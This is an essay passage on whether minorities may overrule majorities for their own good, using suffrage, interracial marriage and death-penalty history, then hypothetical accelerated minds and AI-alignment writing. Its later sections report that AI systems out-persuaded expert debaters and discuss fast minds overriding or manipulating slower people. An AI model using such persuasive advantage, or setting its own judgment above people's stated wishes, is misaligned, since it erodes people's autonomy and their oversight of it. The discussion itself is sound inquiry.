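A defender of vanguard rule can accept most of this record and still point out that majorities have opposed reforms their grandchildren would refuse to give up. On this view, the leaders in Russia, China and Tanzania chose badly, but a minority that chooses well may overrule people and earn their thanks later. The factory party could say that in twenty years the 700 workers who accepted the 4 per cent will be glad of the takeover. Some overruled majorities did later change their minds, but others did not, and those who did were often reconsidering how they had treated other people.

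### Women who opposed votes for women

Women who campaigned against their own right to vote most resemble the factory workers, because they disagreed with the reformers partly about what was good for women. The National Park Service's *Anti-Suffrage in Massachusetts* describes one of the largest such campaigns. In 1882, thirteen women from Boston's leading families formed a committee to petition the state legislature. They argued that men already voted on behalf of their households, that women did more good at home and in charities, and that a woman had more influence without the vote. The association that grew out of this committee had over 35,000 members by 1915.

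Suffragists replied that nobody would have to vote. *Anti-Suffrage Essays*, a 1916 collection by Massachusetts women, calls this a fallacy because the vote was an obligation as well as a privilege, and a conscientious woman would have to add it to duties only she could carry out.

John Stuart Mill argued in *The Subjection of Women* (1869) that society taught girls from early childhood to submit and to live for others. If he was right, some opponents of suffrage had adaptive preferences. This explanation fits the committee's founders less well. Their husbands were legislators, professors and businessmen. The founder married to a state senator could talk to a lawmaker at home, whereas equal suffrage would give her one vote among several hundred thousand, the same as her cook. The National Park Service finds class and ethnic prejudice behind many of the campaign's arguments. These women may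 have understood their own interests quite well but been wrong about what they owed to other women.

In November 1895 Massachusetts held an advisory vote on the question "Is it expedient that municipal suffrage be granted to women?" (Acton Historical Society, *Acton Women's 1895 Vote*, 2016). Women could take part if they registered to vote for local school committees. Ballotpedia's *1895 ballot measures* gives the result as 109,174 in favour and 187,837 against. About 23,000 of these voters were women, and they supported the proposal by 25 to 1, according to When and Where in Boston's *Women's suffrage is overwhelmingly approved by Massachusetts voters*. Men alone voted roughly 87,000 in favour and 187,000 against.

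Both sides claimed women's support. Suffragists cited the 96 per cent of women voters who voted yes. Their opponents had urged women to stay away, and had announced beforehand that women's silence "will not mean consent, but opposition or indifference". The women who voted yes were about 4 per cent of the more than half a million who could have registered.

Neither inference is sound. The women who registered were mostly those who wanted the vote, since an opponent had to register as a voter before she could vote against women's suffrage. A few in the town of Concord did so. Women who stayed at home might have been opposed, indifferent or busy. Women had also made little use of the school vote. When they first gained it in 1879, fewer than 5 per cent registered and 2 per cent voted, according to the Lincoln Historical Society's *The Women of Lincoln and the 19th Amendment*. By announcing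 what silence would mean, the campaigners against suffrage attributed an opinion to women who had not expressed one, much as a vanguard party does.

Suffragists could be just as reluctant to ask. *Anti-Suffrage Essays*, a hostile source, reports that they worked against a 1913 bill that would have let the women of Massachusetts vote yes or no on suffrage. They may have feared losing, but they also had a good argument that did not depend on the result. The law stopped women who wanted to vote, and they had a claim to do so even if most other women did not want to. Letting them vote would not force anyone else to. So even this dispute was largely about freeing some women from a restriction that others were content with, and a suffragist could win it without proving that her opponents had misjudged their own interests.

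Massachusetts men rejected women's suffrage again in 1915, by 65 to 35 per cent. Four years later the state's legislators ratified the Nineteenth Amendment anyway, and women nationwide gained the vote in August 1920. Mass Moments records that the anti-suffrage association soon dissolved and many of its former supporters registered to vote. One of them said on election day, "I didn't believe in suffrage, but it's come." She accepted the change but didn't say she approved of it. Now that other women could vote, an opponent who stayed at home would only have weakened her own side.

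The political scientists Kevin Corder and Christina Wolbrecht estimate that about 36 per cent of eligible women voted in 1920, compared with 68 per cent of men. Women's turnout did not match men's until 1980. Opponents of women's suffrage had been right that many women were not eager to vote, but this was a poor reason to deny the vote to those who wanted it.

In 1924, according to Ballotpedia's *Massachusetts 1924 ballot measures*, 64 per cent of the state's voters agreed that women should be able to hold any state, county or municipal office. Women were now voting too, so this apparent reversal of the 1915 result does not show that most men had come to agree. If two-fifths of the voters were women and all of them voted yes, only 40 per cent of the men needed to. It is better evidence of acceptance that no serious movement to repeal the amendment ever formed, though opponents remained free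 to campaign and their national newspaper, the *Woman Patriot*, continued until 1932.

### Marriage between Black and white Americans

When Gallup first asked Americans in 1958, 4 per cent approved of marriages between Black and white people. That June, Mildred Jeter, a Black woman, and Richard Loving, a white man, married in Washington, D.C., and went home to Virginia, where the police arrested them. A judge suspended their jail sentences on condition that they leave the state for 25 years. In *Loving v. Virginia* (1967), the United States Supreme Court unanimously struck down Virginia's ban on such marriages, and with it the bans in 15 other states.

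Approval had risen to 20 per cent in the first poll after the ruling, according to The Hill's *Americans approval of interracial marriage hits all time high of 94 percent*. The civil rights movement had already been changing opinion for years, so the ruling is unlikely to explain the whole rise. Gallup's *Record-High 86% Approve of Black-White Marriages* shows that disapproval remained more common than approval until 1983, and that a majority approved only in 1997, thirty years after the decision. Baptist News Global notes that approval rose most sharply in the mid-1990s and between 2001 and 2005. Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* reports that approval had reached 94 per cent by 2021.

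Most of the people who approved of interracial marriage in 2021 were too young to have been in the majority the Court overruled in 1967, since anyone who was 18 then was about 72 by 2021. According to Axios' *The rise of interracial marriage* (2022), 91 per cent of Americans aged 50 or over approved, and 98 per cent of those under 30. Some older people must have changed their minds, but many opponents had died.

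The judges held that the ban denied the Lovings equal protection of the law and a basic liberty. They did not say that white Virginians had misunderstood their own interests, or would have wanted the couple to marry if they had seen things clearly. Under the judges' reasoning, the Lovings would have had the same right to live in Virginia even if the ban had suited white voters perfectly and approval had stayed at 20 per cent. The case is therefore not the precedent a vanguard party would like it to be, even though an educated few overruled a large majority and almost everyone now agrees with them.

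Some opponents of segregation argued that it harmed white people too. Martin Luther King Jr. wrote in 1963 that it gave the segregator "a false sense of superiority". If he was right, white people had a further reason to welcome the change, but the Court did not need that reason. The factory party justifies its takeover only by saying that the 700 workers will be better off, and does not claim to be rescuing anyone from them. The marriage polls show that a majority can be badly wrong about how to treat other people, but they are much weaker evidence of how often people misjudge what is good for themselves.

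### Abolishing the death penalty

During France's 1981 presidential campaign, François Mitterrand promised to abolish the death penalty, which polls showed much of the public supported. Mortimer, in *France's anti-democratic streak*, cites a 1980 survey in which 61 per cent opposed abolition. Mitterrand won, and his justice minister, Robert Badinter, introduced an abolition bill, which the National Assembly passed in September by more than three to one.

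The French have not changed their minds about the death penalty as Americans did about marriage. Ipsos bva's *Fractures françaises* (2025) includes a yearly question on whether France should restore it. Support was 45 per cent in 2014, 44 per cent in 2019, 55 per cent in 2020 and 52 per cent in October 2025, so opinion was still about evenly divided more than four decades after abolition.

CSA's *Balise d'opinion* (2026) found 68 per cent in favour of a referendum on restoring the death penalty for crimes against children, but this may not show stronger demand for the penalty itself. CSA asked the question on 10 June 2026, while the country was reacting to the death of an 11-year-old girl named Lyhanna, as CNEWS's *Sondage : 68% des Français souhaitent un référendum* (2026) explains. A person can want a referendum without wanting executions. In the CSA poll, 57 per cent of supporters of the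 left-wing party La France insoumise favoured a vote, but eight months earlier only 36 per cent of that party's and the Communists' supporters had told Ipsos that they wanted the penalty back. Even the far-right National Rally has said that it will not propose restoration but would respect a referendum that chose it, according to franceinfo's *Affaire Lyhanna* (2026).

In the CSA poll, 90 per cent of people aged 18 to 24 wanted the referendum, compared with 54 per cent of those aged 65 or over. This suggests that people who grow up after an unpopular reform do not necessarily take it for granted. The youngest group probably had only about a hundred members, and they were answering days after a shocking crime. But in the Ipsos survey, too, retired people were slightly less keen on restoring the penalty than the public as a whole.

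Opinion moved further in Britain, where Parliament suspended hanging for murder in 1965 and made the change permanent in 1969, against the wishes of most voters. In the British Social Attitudes survey, support for the death penalty fell from about three-quarters in the 1980s to 48 per cent in 2014. The issue is still debated there too. Barber (2026) reports in *Lee Anderson accused of wanting to copy authoritarian regimes* that a Reform MP called for a referendum on it in September 2026.

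Canada abolished the death penalty for murder in 1976. In June 2026, 60 per cent of Canadians wanted it back, according to Western Standard's *Support for death penalty reaches 60% in Canada*. But when the same survey asked them to choose a punishment for convicted murderers, 49 per cent preferred life imprisonment without parole and 39 per cent preferred death, so a politician could cite either answer as the will of the people.

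Supporters of abolition mostly defend it on behalf of the people whom the state would execute. Speaking in Paris in June 2026, President Emmanuel Macron said that no crime gives society the power to deny a person's place in humanity. Demotivateur's *Emmanuel Macron reste opposé à la peine de mort* (2026) also quotes him as saying that the penalty does not deter. This second argument is about voters' own safety. It is a claim about means, which evidence can correct, but correcting it may change few minds. In Pew Research Center's *Most Americans Favor the Death Penalty for Those Convicted of Murder* (2026), 66 per cent of Americans favoured the penalty and 59 per cent thought that it did not deter serious crime, so at least 25 per cent must have held both views.

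An abolitionist can reasonably say that these polls do not show he was wrong, since a prisoner's rights do not depend on how many people want him hanged. But he cannot then treat the 94 per cent as proof that the Supreme Court was right about marriage. If later approval vindicates overruling a majority, a lack of later approval must count against it. This test applies more strongly to the factory party, because it promised to benefit the workers themselves. If half of them still want the old contract back after forty years, the party has failed by its own standard.

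### How an override can win approval

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin suggested in 1972 that parents may restrict a child partly because of what the child will come to welcome. A boy whose father makes him learn to swim may thank him for it at 30. But a sect that keeps its children away from outside books and people may also raise grateful adults. We trust the swimmer's gratitude more because he understands what his father spared him, and because his father did not have to control what he later read and heard to secure it.

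Approval can also grow without anyone changing his mind. Suppose a party seizes a factory and 300 of its 1,000 workers approve. Over the next ten years, 400 of the other 700 leave, and the party replaces them with people who wanted to work in a worker-run plant. A survey now finds 700 in favour and 300 against. The newcomers' approval doesn't show that the takeover was good for the people who left.

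A government can do the same to a whole country, and it also runs the schools and decides what newspapers may print. By the time it asks people what they think, some of its opponents may be in exile and others may have learned to keep quiet. A ruler who agrees with Fichte that people's later insight justifies compelling them has a reason to make sure they gain that insight.

Some people cannot give an opinion because the policy killed them. A Chinese farmer whose family survived the famine may think that Mao's government did more good than harm, but nobody can ask those who starved. Majorities have silenced people in this way too. In 1950 Britain hanged Timothy Evans for the murder of his baby daughter, so no later survey of citizens' satisfaction could include him. Britain pardoned him in 1966, after another man's guilt had become clear.

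The examples people choose are another source of error. Defenders of enlightened minorities usually mention abolitionists and suffragists, and less often the doctors and biologists who persuaded American states to sterilise people they classed as feeble-minded. Virginia passed such a law in March 1924, on the same day as the Racial Integrity Act, under which it later prosecuted the Lovings. The sterilisation law stated that the operation could promote the patient's own health as well as the welfare of society. The Supreme Court upheld it by eight votes to one in 1927, though its judges were no less educated than those who decided the Lovings' case in 1967. Surgeons then sterilised more than 7,000 Virginians.

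Prohibition is even closer to the vanguard's claim, because its supporters wanted to save drinkers from themselves as well as protect their families. They won a constitutional ban on the sale of alcohol in 1919, and many expected Americans to be grateful after a few years of sobriety. In 1933 nearly three-quarters of those who voted on the question chose repeal. We would have to count these cases along with the famous successes to judge how often confident minorities turn out to be right, and nobody has a complete list.

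### Which endorsements still count

Later approval is good evidence when it comes from the people who objected, since they can compare the new arrangement with what they feared. Their children have lived only under the new arrangement and may know the old one from textbooks written by the side that won. It also matters whether people can still choose the old way of life. After 1920, an American woman who disliked politics could still choose not to vote, and a white Virginian who disapproved of the Lovings' marriage could still marry a white woman. Tanzania's villagers had no such choice until officials lost interest. Many families then returned to their old land, which was clearer evidence of their views than any government survey would have been.

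Critics must also be free to speak, and people must have some way of undoing the change, because otherwise they may praise what they cannot escape. The cases compare as follows:

| Change | Who approved later | Could critics speak? | Could people reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for women in Massachusetts | Partly the same voters, but the electorate had doubled | Yes | By amending the US Constitution |
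| Interracial marriage in the United States | Mostly later generations | Yes | By a constitutional amendment or a new ruling |
| Abolition of the death penalty in France | About half the public still disagrees | Yes | By ordinary law until 2007, and since then by constitutional amendment |
| Communist rule in East Germany, as people remembered it in 2009 | Many who had lived under it | Only after 1989 | Not until the government lost power |

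The eastern Germans who praised their old state in 2009 spoke freely and from experience, so their answers deserve some weight. But people can miss the security of that life without approving of the government's refusal to hold free elections, and East Germans voted the ruling party out at their first opportunity, in 1990.

None of the reforms people now admire required a party to take permanent control of the state. Suffragists relied heavily on persuasion. According to Ballotpedia's *State women's suffrage ballot measures*, 15 states adopted women's suffrage by popular vote before the Nineteenth Amendment, nine of them after rejecting it at the first attempt. Oregon and South Dakota each voted on it six times. Even getting a vote was difficult. According to the suffragist history in Infoplease's *Women's Suffrage*, only 17 referendums were held in forty years because legislatures in most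 eastern states would not put the question to the voters.

The French and Massachusetts legislators who defied majority opinion could lose their seats for it. Mitterrand had announced before the election that he intended to abolish the death penalty, so voters knew his plans, though they had many other reasons to vote for him. In 1986 French voters gave the right a majority in parliament, and it left abolition in place. The new prime minister, Jacques Chirac, had voted for abolition himself. The judges in *Loving* did not have to face the voters, which makes a court ruling harder to defend as democracy, but they settled only one question about what the state could forbid and had no power to appoint Virginia's governor, close its newspapers or cancel its next election.

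Persuading a majority takes time, and who is harmed by the delay depends on whose interests are at stake. Oregon first voted on women's suffrage in 1884 and adopted it in 1912. For those 28 years, women who wanted the vote had to wait for men to change their minds, which is a strong argument for not leaving such questions to the majority. If the factory party loses a ballot on the takeover, any harm falls mostly on those who voted against it. They can read the accounts of worker-run plants and vote again next year, so the party has much less reason to hurry than the women of Oregon had.

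## Minds that think faster claiming to know better

A year between ballots gives the factory's workers time to reconsider the takeover. In that year, someone whose mind ran a thousand times faster could think about it for the equivalent of a thousand years. An *accelerated mind* is a human mind, enhanced or running on a computer, that thinks many times faster than an ordinary human. No such mind exists. In 2024 researchers published a map of the connections in a fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. But an accelerated person could make a stronger version of the vanguard's claim than any party did, by saying that she had already done the thinking other people had no time for.

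At a thousandfold speed-up, she would have this much time to think:

| Ordinary time | Thinking time |
|---|---|
| A one-minute answer | 17 hours |
| An hour's meeting | 6 weeks |
| A day | 2.7 years |
| A month's public consultation | 82 years |
| A four-year term of office | 4,000 years |

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term *speed superintelligence* for a mind that does what a human mind does, but much faster. In a passage from his book *Superintelligence* (2014), reprinted in *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), he imagined a copy of a human brain running at 10,000 times normal speed. It could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. If a friend dropped a teacup, it could watch the cup fall for several hours, though a one-metre drop would seem to last only about an hour and a quarter. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's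 summary of the book, Bostrom distinguished this from *quality* superintelligence, which can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all.

Suppose a welder is among the 700 workers who accept the 4 per cent on Monday, and her mind then runs a thousand times faster until Friday, when the union is due to sign the agreement. By then she has done 11 years of thinking. She has read the accounts of every worker-run plant that publishes them, found contradictions in her old opinions, and come to want the takeover. She tells the others that they would want it too if they had thought about it for as long. No party in the historical record could say this, because its members had lived about as long as the workers had. The welder is also reporting thoughts that one of the 700 has actually had, while Lukács had to impute thoughts to workers who had never had them.

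Few writers have considered what accelerated humans might demand of slower ones. The closest work is about AI, so applying it to the welder requires inference.

### What humanity would want if it thought faster

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asked what aim the builders of a superintelligent machine should give it if they could choose any. He proposed that it act on what humanity would wish if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. He did not want the builders to give it their own values, which might be mistaken.

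He illustrated most of these conditions with a man called Fred. Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. If he *knew more* he would ask for box B, so in this sense he wants box B. Someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would find a simpler way after another week's thought, and that is what he would want if he *thought faster*, a phrase that also covers thinking better. The third condition concerns people's wishes about their own character. Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. His real motive is hatred, though he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. If he did, his plan would horrify him, so the machine should not count it as something he wants.

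The fourth condition rules out asking what each person would come to want by deciding alone "in a padded cell". People change through living with others, so a prediction of what they would want has to include how they would influence each other.

Yudkowsky also required people's extrapolated wishes to converge. Where nobody can predict what people would want, the machine should leave their options open. Where their wishes conflict, it has to compare how strong and consistent they are as well as how many people hold them, so a weak and confused preference of 60 per cent could lose to a strong, clear one of 10 per cent. The machine should also count only the desires that people would want it to count, and replace the whole procedure if they would prefer another.

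A later account of the proposal, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, illustrates convergence with two examples. Even after learning more, nearly everyone would still object to being turned into paperclips, so the AI should prevent it. People would probably go on disagreeing about pizza toppings, so the AI should leave those alone. At the factory, all 1,000 workers would probably agree after reflection that no machine should be left unguarded. The takeover looks more like the pizza example, because the toolmaker and the apprentice have different reasons for what they want, and more thought would not change the difference in their ages.

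Yudkowsky gave two reasons to expect some agreement: many disputes rest on mistakes of fact, and hatreds tend to cancel out while goodwill adds up. But he offered no evidence that this would be enough, and he accepted that humanity might turn out not to want anything in particular. In that case, he wrote, the attempt should fail visibly and safely, without the machine forcing an answer.

The welder can claim to meet the first two conditions, since she knows more than she did on Monday and has had longer to think. But she lived through 11 years while the other workers lived through four days, so they have not grown up together in any sense. She has been in something close to the padded cell. Convergence also depends on what the other 999 would want, and her own change of mind cannot establish that.

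### Whether anyone may check the answer

Yudkowsky considered letting a "Last Judge" look at the outcome the machine predicted and answer only yes or no, though he was not sure the machine would need one. Its builders could also shut it down at any time before the final decision, but they were forbidden to adjust the result to suit themselves.

He saw that such a check could do harm. Many Americans of 1800 would have been appalled by the America of 2000, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A judge from 1800 might have vetoed a better society. Arbital makes the same point with ancient Greeks who design such a machine. They will be tempted to override it if they look at its plans and see no glorious deaths in battle, but if they virtuously refuse to look, they may miss a fault that kills everyone.

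The Last Judge is one appointed person, whose approval does not amount to the public's consent. Yudkowsky thought direct voting was a bad idea for the present because people's decisions do not match what they would want on reflection. He expected the machine to give way to direct voting once people had become wise enough but, like Mill in his exception for colonial rule, set no date. He defended the plan on the grounds that the machine would consult the extrapolated wishes of every living person and give its builders no extra say. That does distinguish it from a vanguard party, but the welder cannot use the same defence because she has consulted only her own wishes.

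Yudkowsky was much stricter about humans who claim to know what other humans want. In everyday life, he wrote, a helpful person should not go beyond what a friend would readily agree to. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". His reasons were that people are bad at predicting what others would want and too inclined to interfere in other people's lives for their own good. He thought different precautions applied to machines. An accelerated human seems to fall in between. Speed might make the welder better at predicting what her colleagues would want, but she would still have the human inclination to interfere, and much more time to find excuses for it.

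### The four steps at a thousandfold speed

The welder can attribute the workers' vote to haste instead of ideology, and she may be able to prove it. She could read a 400-page contract in about a minute and find a clause on page 312 that lets the owner dismiss anyone at a month's notice. If a worker has told her that he accepted the offer because he wanted a secure job, she can show him the clause. Speed helps a great deal with reading, calculating and comparing what people say with what they sign. But a quick decision is not necessarily a distorted one. The toolmaker had to work out how a takeover would affect her pension and her working day, and an evening may have been long enough.

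The second step requires an account of what the workers would want instead. The welder's case shows what one person came to want after 11 years of thought. Critics of full-information accounts have pointed out that someone else might reach a different conclusion, or learn the same facts in a different order and want something else. If her mind ran on a computer, she could test part of this. *Superintelligence 5* notes that digital minds could be duplicated, so she might make 20 copies of herself as she was on Monday and give each the same documents in a different order. If 12 came to favour the takeover and eight still preferred the 4 per cent, her conclusion would depend a lot on what she happened to read first. If all 20 agreed, she would know that her view was stable, but not whether other workers would share it, because every copy would have started as her.

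Someone would have to speed up the toolmaker's thinking to learn what the toolmaker would want after 11 years' thought. Yudkowsky gave a similar answer to a reader who suggested that a few unusually wise people might make better guides than humanity as a whole. He strongly disliked giving the wise more weight because it "smacks of disenfranchisement". If even the wisest people need to think further, he asked, why not apply the same reasoning to everyone? On this view, the welder should ask for the treatment to be available to any worker who wants it, so that those workers can vote again for themselves.

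The third step is harder for her than it seems, because much of what she needs to know arrives at ordinary speed. A worker-run plant publishes its accounts once a year, which for her would be once in a thousand years. She cannot think her way to the results of a five-year pay cut that nobody has tried. If she talked to each of the 1,000 workers for half an hour, one after another, the conversations would take her 57 years. She would be strongly tempted to stop asking and work out what they would probably say. (She might be able to slow herself down to listen, but she would have to want to.)

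The comparison of speeds also understates how much thinking the workers do together. The welder does 82 years' worth in a month, but so do 1,000 ordinary people between them. She has a large advantage on problems that one mind has to work through as a whole, such as a long proof. *Superintelligence 5* points out that a group can only keep up on tasks it can divide, and loses time in communicating. But deciding what would be good for 1,000 people is fairly easy to divide, because each of them knows things about her own life that the others do not. The same summary says groups often benefit from their members' varied knowledge, though it adds that one fast mind could try varied approaches in turn. The welder would have to imagine being 61 with a pension to protect, which the toolmaker knows from experience.

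Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* trusts such reports more than most writers do. It argues that if a sufficiently intelligent and trustworthy AI told you that you would stop wanting to eat cows after thinking about it, you would have learned something about whether eating cows is right. This is reasonable given its assumptions, one of which is that the AI has a good model of *your* mind. The welder has an excellent model of her own mind as it was on Monday, but she still needs to show that she has a good model of the toolmaker's mind.

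None of this affects the fourth step. Estlund's question about what makes the expert the boss applies equally, however quickly the expert thinks. Yudkowsky held that even the machine he proposed, which would take everyone's wishes into account, would have "no moral authority", and that nobody would be obliged to change their opinions to match its answer.

### Someone else by Friday

The welder may also have become a different sort of person. After 11 years she might still remember worrying about the rent, but if she stayed accelerated for a month, she would have spent most of her life away from the factory. The workers could reasonably ask whether she was still describing what people like them would want.

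Yudkowsky measured this problem by what he called *distance*. The distance is short if a person would accept the conclusion as soon as someone explained it, medium if it would take long education and argument to seem obvious, and long if the person would find it incomprehensible. He wrote that if our remote future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot understand, this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but perhaps a good reason not to destroy the cheesecakes we have. He therefore thought a warning from a distant self deserved more weight than an instruction, although by the end of the essay he had dropped this rule from the machine's starting design. Under this rule, the workers would have more reason to listen to the welder if she said "don't sign today" than if she said "seize the plant".

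Elections do not solve the problem at this speed. If voters elected a councillor for four years and she then began to think a thousand times faster, she would have done 4,000 years of thinking since her campaign promises by the end of her term. Even with daily elections, she would have 2.7 years' worth of thinking between votes in which to change her mind.

The workers need to know whether the welder's conclusions are good evidence of what they would conclude, and that evidence gets weaker as her life becomes less like theirs. This is true even if she has a fair claim to be the same person, only wiser, as she does if she changed by learning and reasoning. People change in ordinary life too, and nobody dismisses a woman of 60 because she has outgrown the opinions she held at 20.

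### When agreement proves little

The welder could avoid overriding anyone by persuading the others before Friday. Their agreement would normally be the best evidence that she was right about what they wanted, but it would be much weaker evidence if she could have talked them into anything.

Research on AI suggests how this might happen. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how far AI systems and skilled humans could shift people's views on British policy questions in typed conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the positions they expected to argue best, did about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for cash prizes. The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 percentage points compared with a chat about something unrelated, and the AI systems raised it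 by a further 4.6 points. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group of human persuaders. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity.

Much of the AI systems' advantage seems to have come from speed. The debaters took 95 seconds to write replies of about 54 words, while the AI systems wrote 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to about 51 words and made it wait about 92 seconds, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI that beat them.

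The study tested AI systems, not accelerated humans, and about half of the people who initially disagreed with them were not persuaded. It still suggests that someone who can produce facts faster than others can weigh them has an advantage that does not depend on being right. Making the welder write short messages slowly would remove some of that advantage, but a 92-second pause would still give her the equivalent of 26 hours to plan each reply.

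A worker's agreement can be much weaker evidence when the persuader would probably have won it either way. Suppose an ordinary organiser persuades 60 workers in 100 when a takeover would be good for them, and 20 in 100 when it would be bad. If an observer thinks both cases equally likely and then sees one worker agree, she should raise her estimate that the takeover would be good from 50 to 75 per cent. If the welder persuades 90 in 100 in the first case and 85 in the second, the same agreement should raise her estimate only to 51 per cent.

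*Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, an online essay about AI, argues that nobody has found a principled way to separate good advice from manipulation, because people's goals are unsettled and even true information can change them. It considers testing whether a conversation moves someone towards what she would have concluded alone, with unlimited time and in good conditions. Applying that test at the factory would require someone to say what the toolmaker would have concluded, and the welder is the one who claims to know. The workers would do better to hear a second accelerated person argue for the 4 per cent, and then take a week to decide without either advocate present.

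### What the parties' record suggests

People under party rule often kept quiet because they were afraid. An accelerated government could lose touch even with people who spoke freely, because they spoke slowly. If its members thought a thousand times faster than ordinary people and made one important decision in each day they experienced, they would make 7,000 in an ordinary week. If villagers took that week to discover that a new well was dry and write a letter about it, thousands of later decisions might already depend on the one they were complaining about.

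The government could wait for the letter before building anything else. Mao promised to wait for the masses and kept that promise for about ten years. To a mind running a thousand times faster than ours, a month's wait would feel like about 83 years. If the mind ran on a computer, its operators could presumably slow it down or pause it so that the wait didn't feel so long. A ruler that refused to slow down during a consultation would therefore be choosing not to wait.

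An accelerated ruler could also explain away disagreement in a way no one could test. It could tell anyone who objects to come back after 11 years' thought, which nobody could do in time. When a party told a worker to complete years of political education first, the worker could at least finish the course.

The Bolsheviks gave up seizing grain after strikes and revolts, because they needed people to grow food, work in factories and serve in the army. Rulers who think much faster than everyone else, and who could design machines to do these things, might need nobody's cooperation. If so, the slower majority would lose the means of protest that worked best against vanguard parties.

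In other respects the comparison is unfair to accelerated minds. The Bolsheviks faced civil war and economic collapse, and several parties relied on poor theories about farming and prices. Someone with 82 years to think in a month could check her theory against every available record before acting on it. In an emergency, she would also have less excuse than an ordinary minister for not explaining herself to the public, since she could write out her reasons in the time the minister took to read the first telegram.

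She could also prove herself on questions that anyone can check. The welder might seal in an envelope her forecasts of next year's output, injuries and resignations at 50 worker-run plants. If she was right about 45 of the plants and the best ordinary accountant was right about 30, the workers would have good reason to trust her on what a takeover would do to their pay. The parties' forecasts rarely faced a test like this. A forecast would deserve even more trust if two accelerated people from different backgrounds reached it separately. But a record of accurate forecasts would not show that she knew what a vote on production was worth to the toolmaker.

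### Very unequal minds

The gap might be in understanding as well as speed. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer explores this in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* by imagining humans whose whole purpose is to serve ants. He writes about superintelligent AI and sets aside enhanced or emulated humans, so his conclusions apply to accelerated minds only by inference.

In one of Conitzer's stories, humans have set up a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans do. The council gave up asking the ants long ago. After some controversy, it decides that they would like to travel at close to the speed of light so that they could watch other colonies develop quickly, and engineers build the spaceships. Conitzer doubts that there is any fact about what ants would want, because an ant that understood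 relativity would no longer be much like an ant. The council's members are sincere and know far more than the ants, but he suspects that such a council would end up acting on its own view of what is good for ants.

A human who is only faster should not be in this position. Conitzer discusses the possibility that AI will surpass humans only slightly, so that people could still contribute usefully with a lot of effort and help. The welder's case seems similar. Another human could follow each step of her reasoning, even if there are 11 years of steps, and she has plenty of time to find a short version and mark the points where a reader is most likely to disagree. If she says no explanation is possible, she is claiming a difference in understanding, and speed alone is not evidence of that.

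His other stories count against being too strict. In one, humans may act for the ants only in ways that ants can recognise. When a fungus strikes, they can steer infected ants away from the colony, but they may not use an antifungal treatment because no ant could understand it. Many colonies die as a result. If humans banned everything faster minds did that they could not follow, they might likewise refuse something that would save their lives.

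Unlike ants, people can consent to things they do not fully understand. Most patients who take an antibiotic could not explain how it works. If an accelerated doctor offered them a drug whose chemistry no ordinary chemist could follow, they could look at what happened to earlier patients and decide whether to take it.
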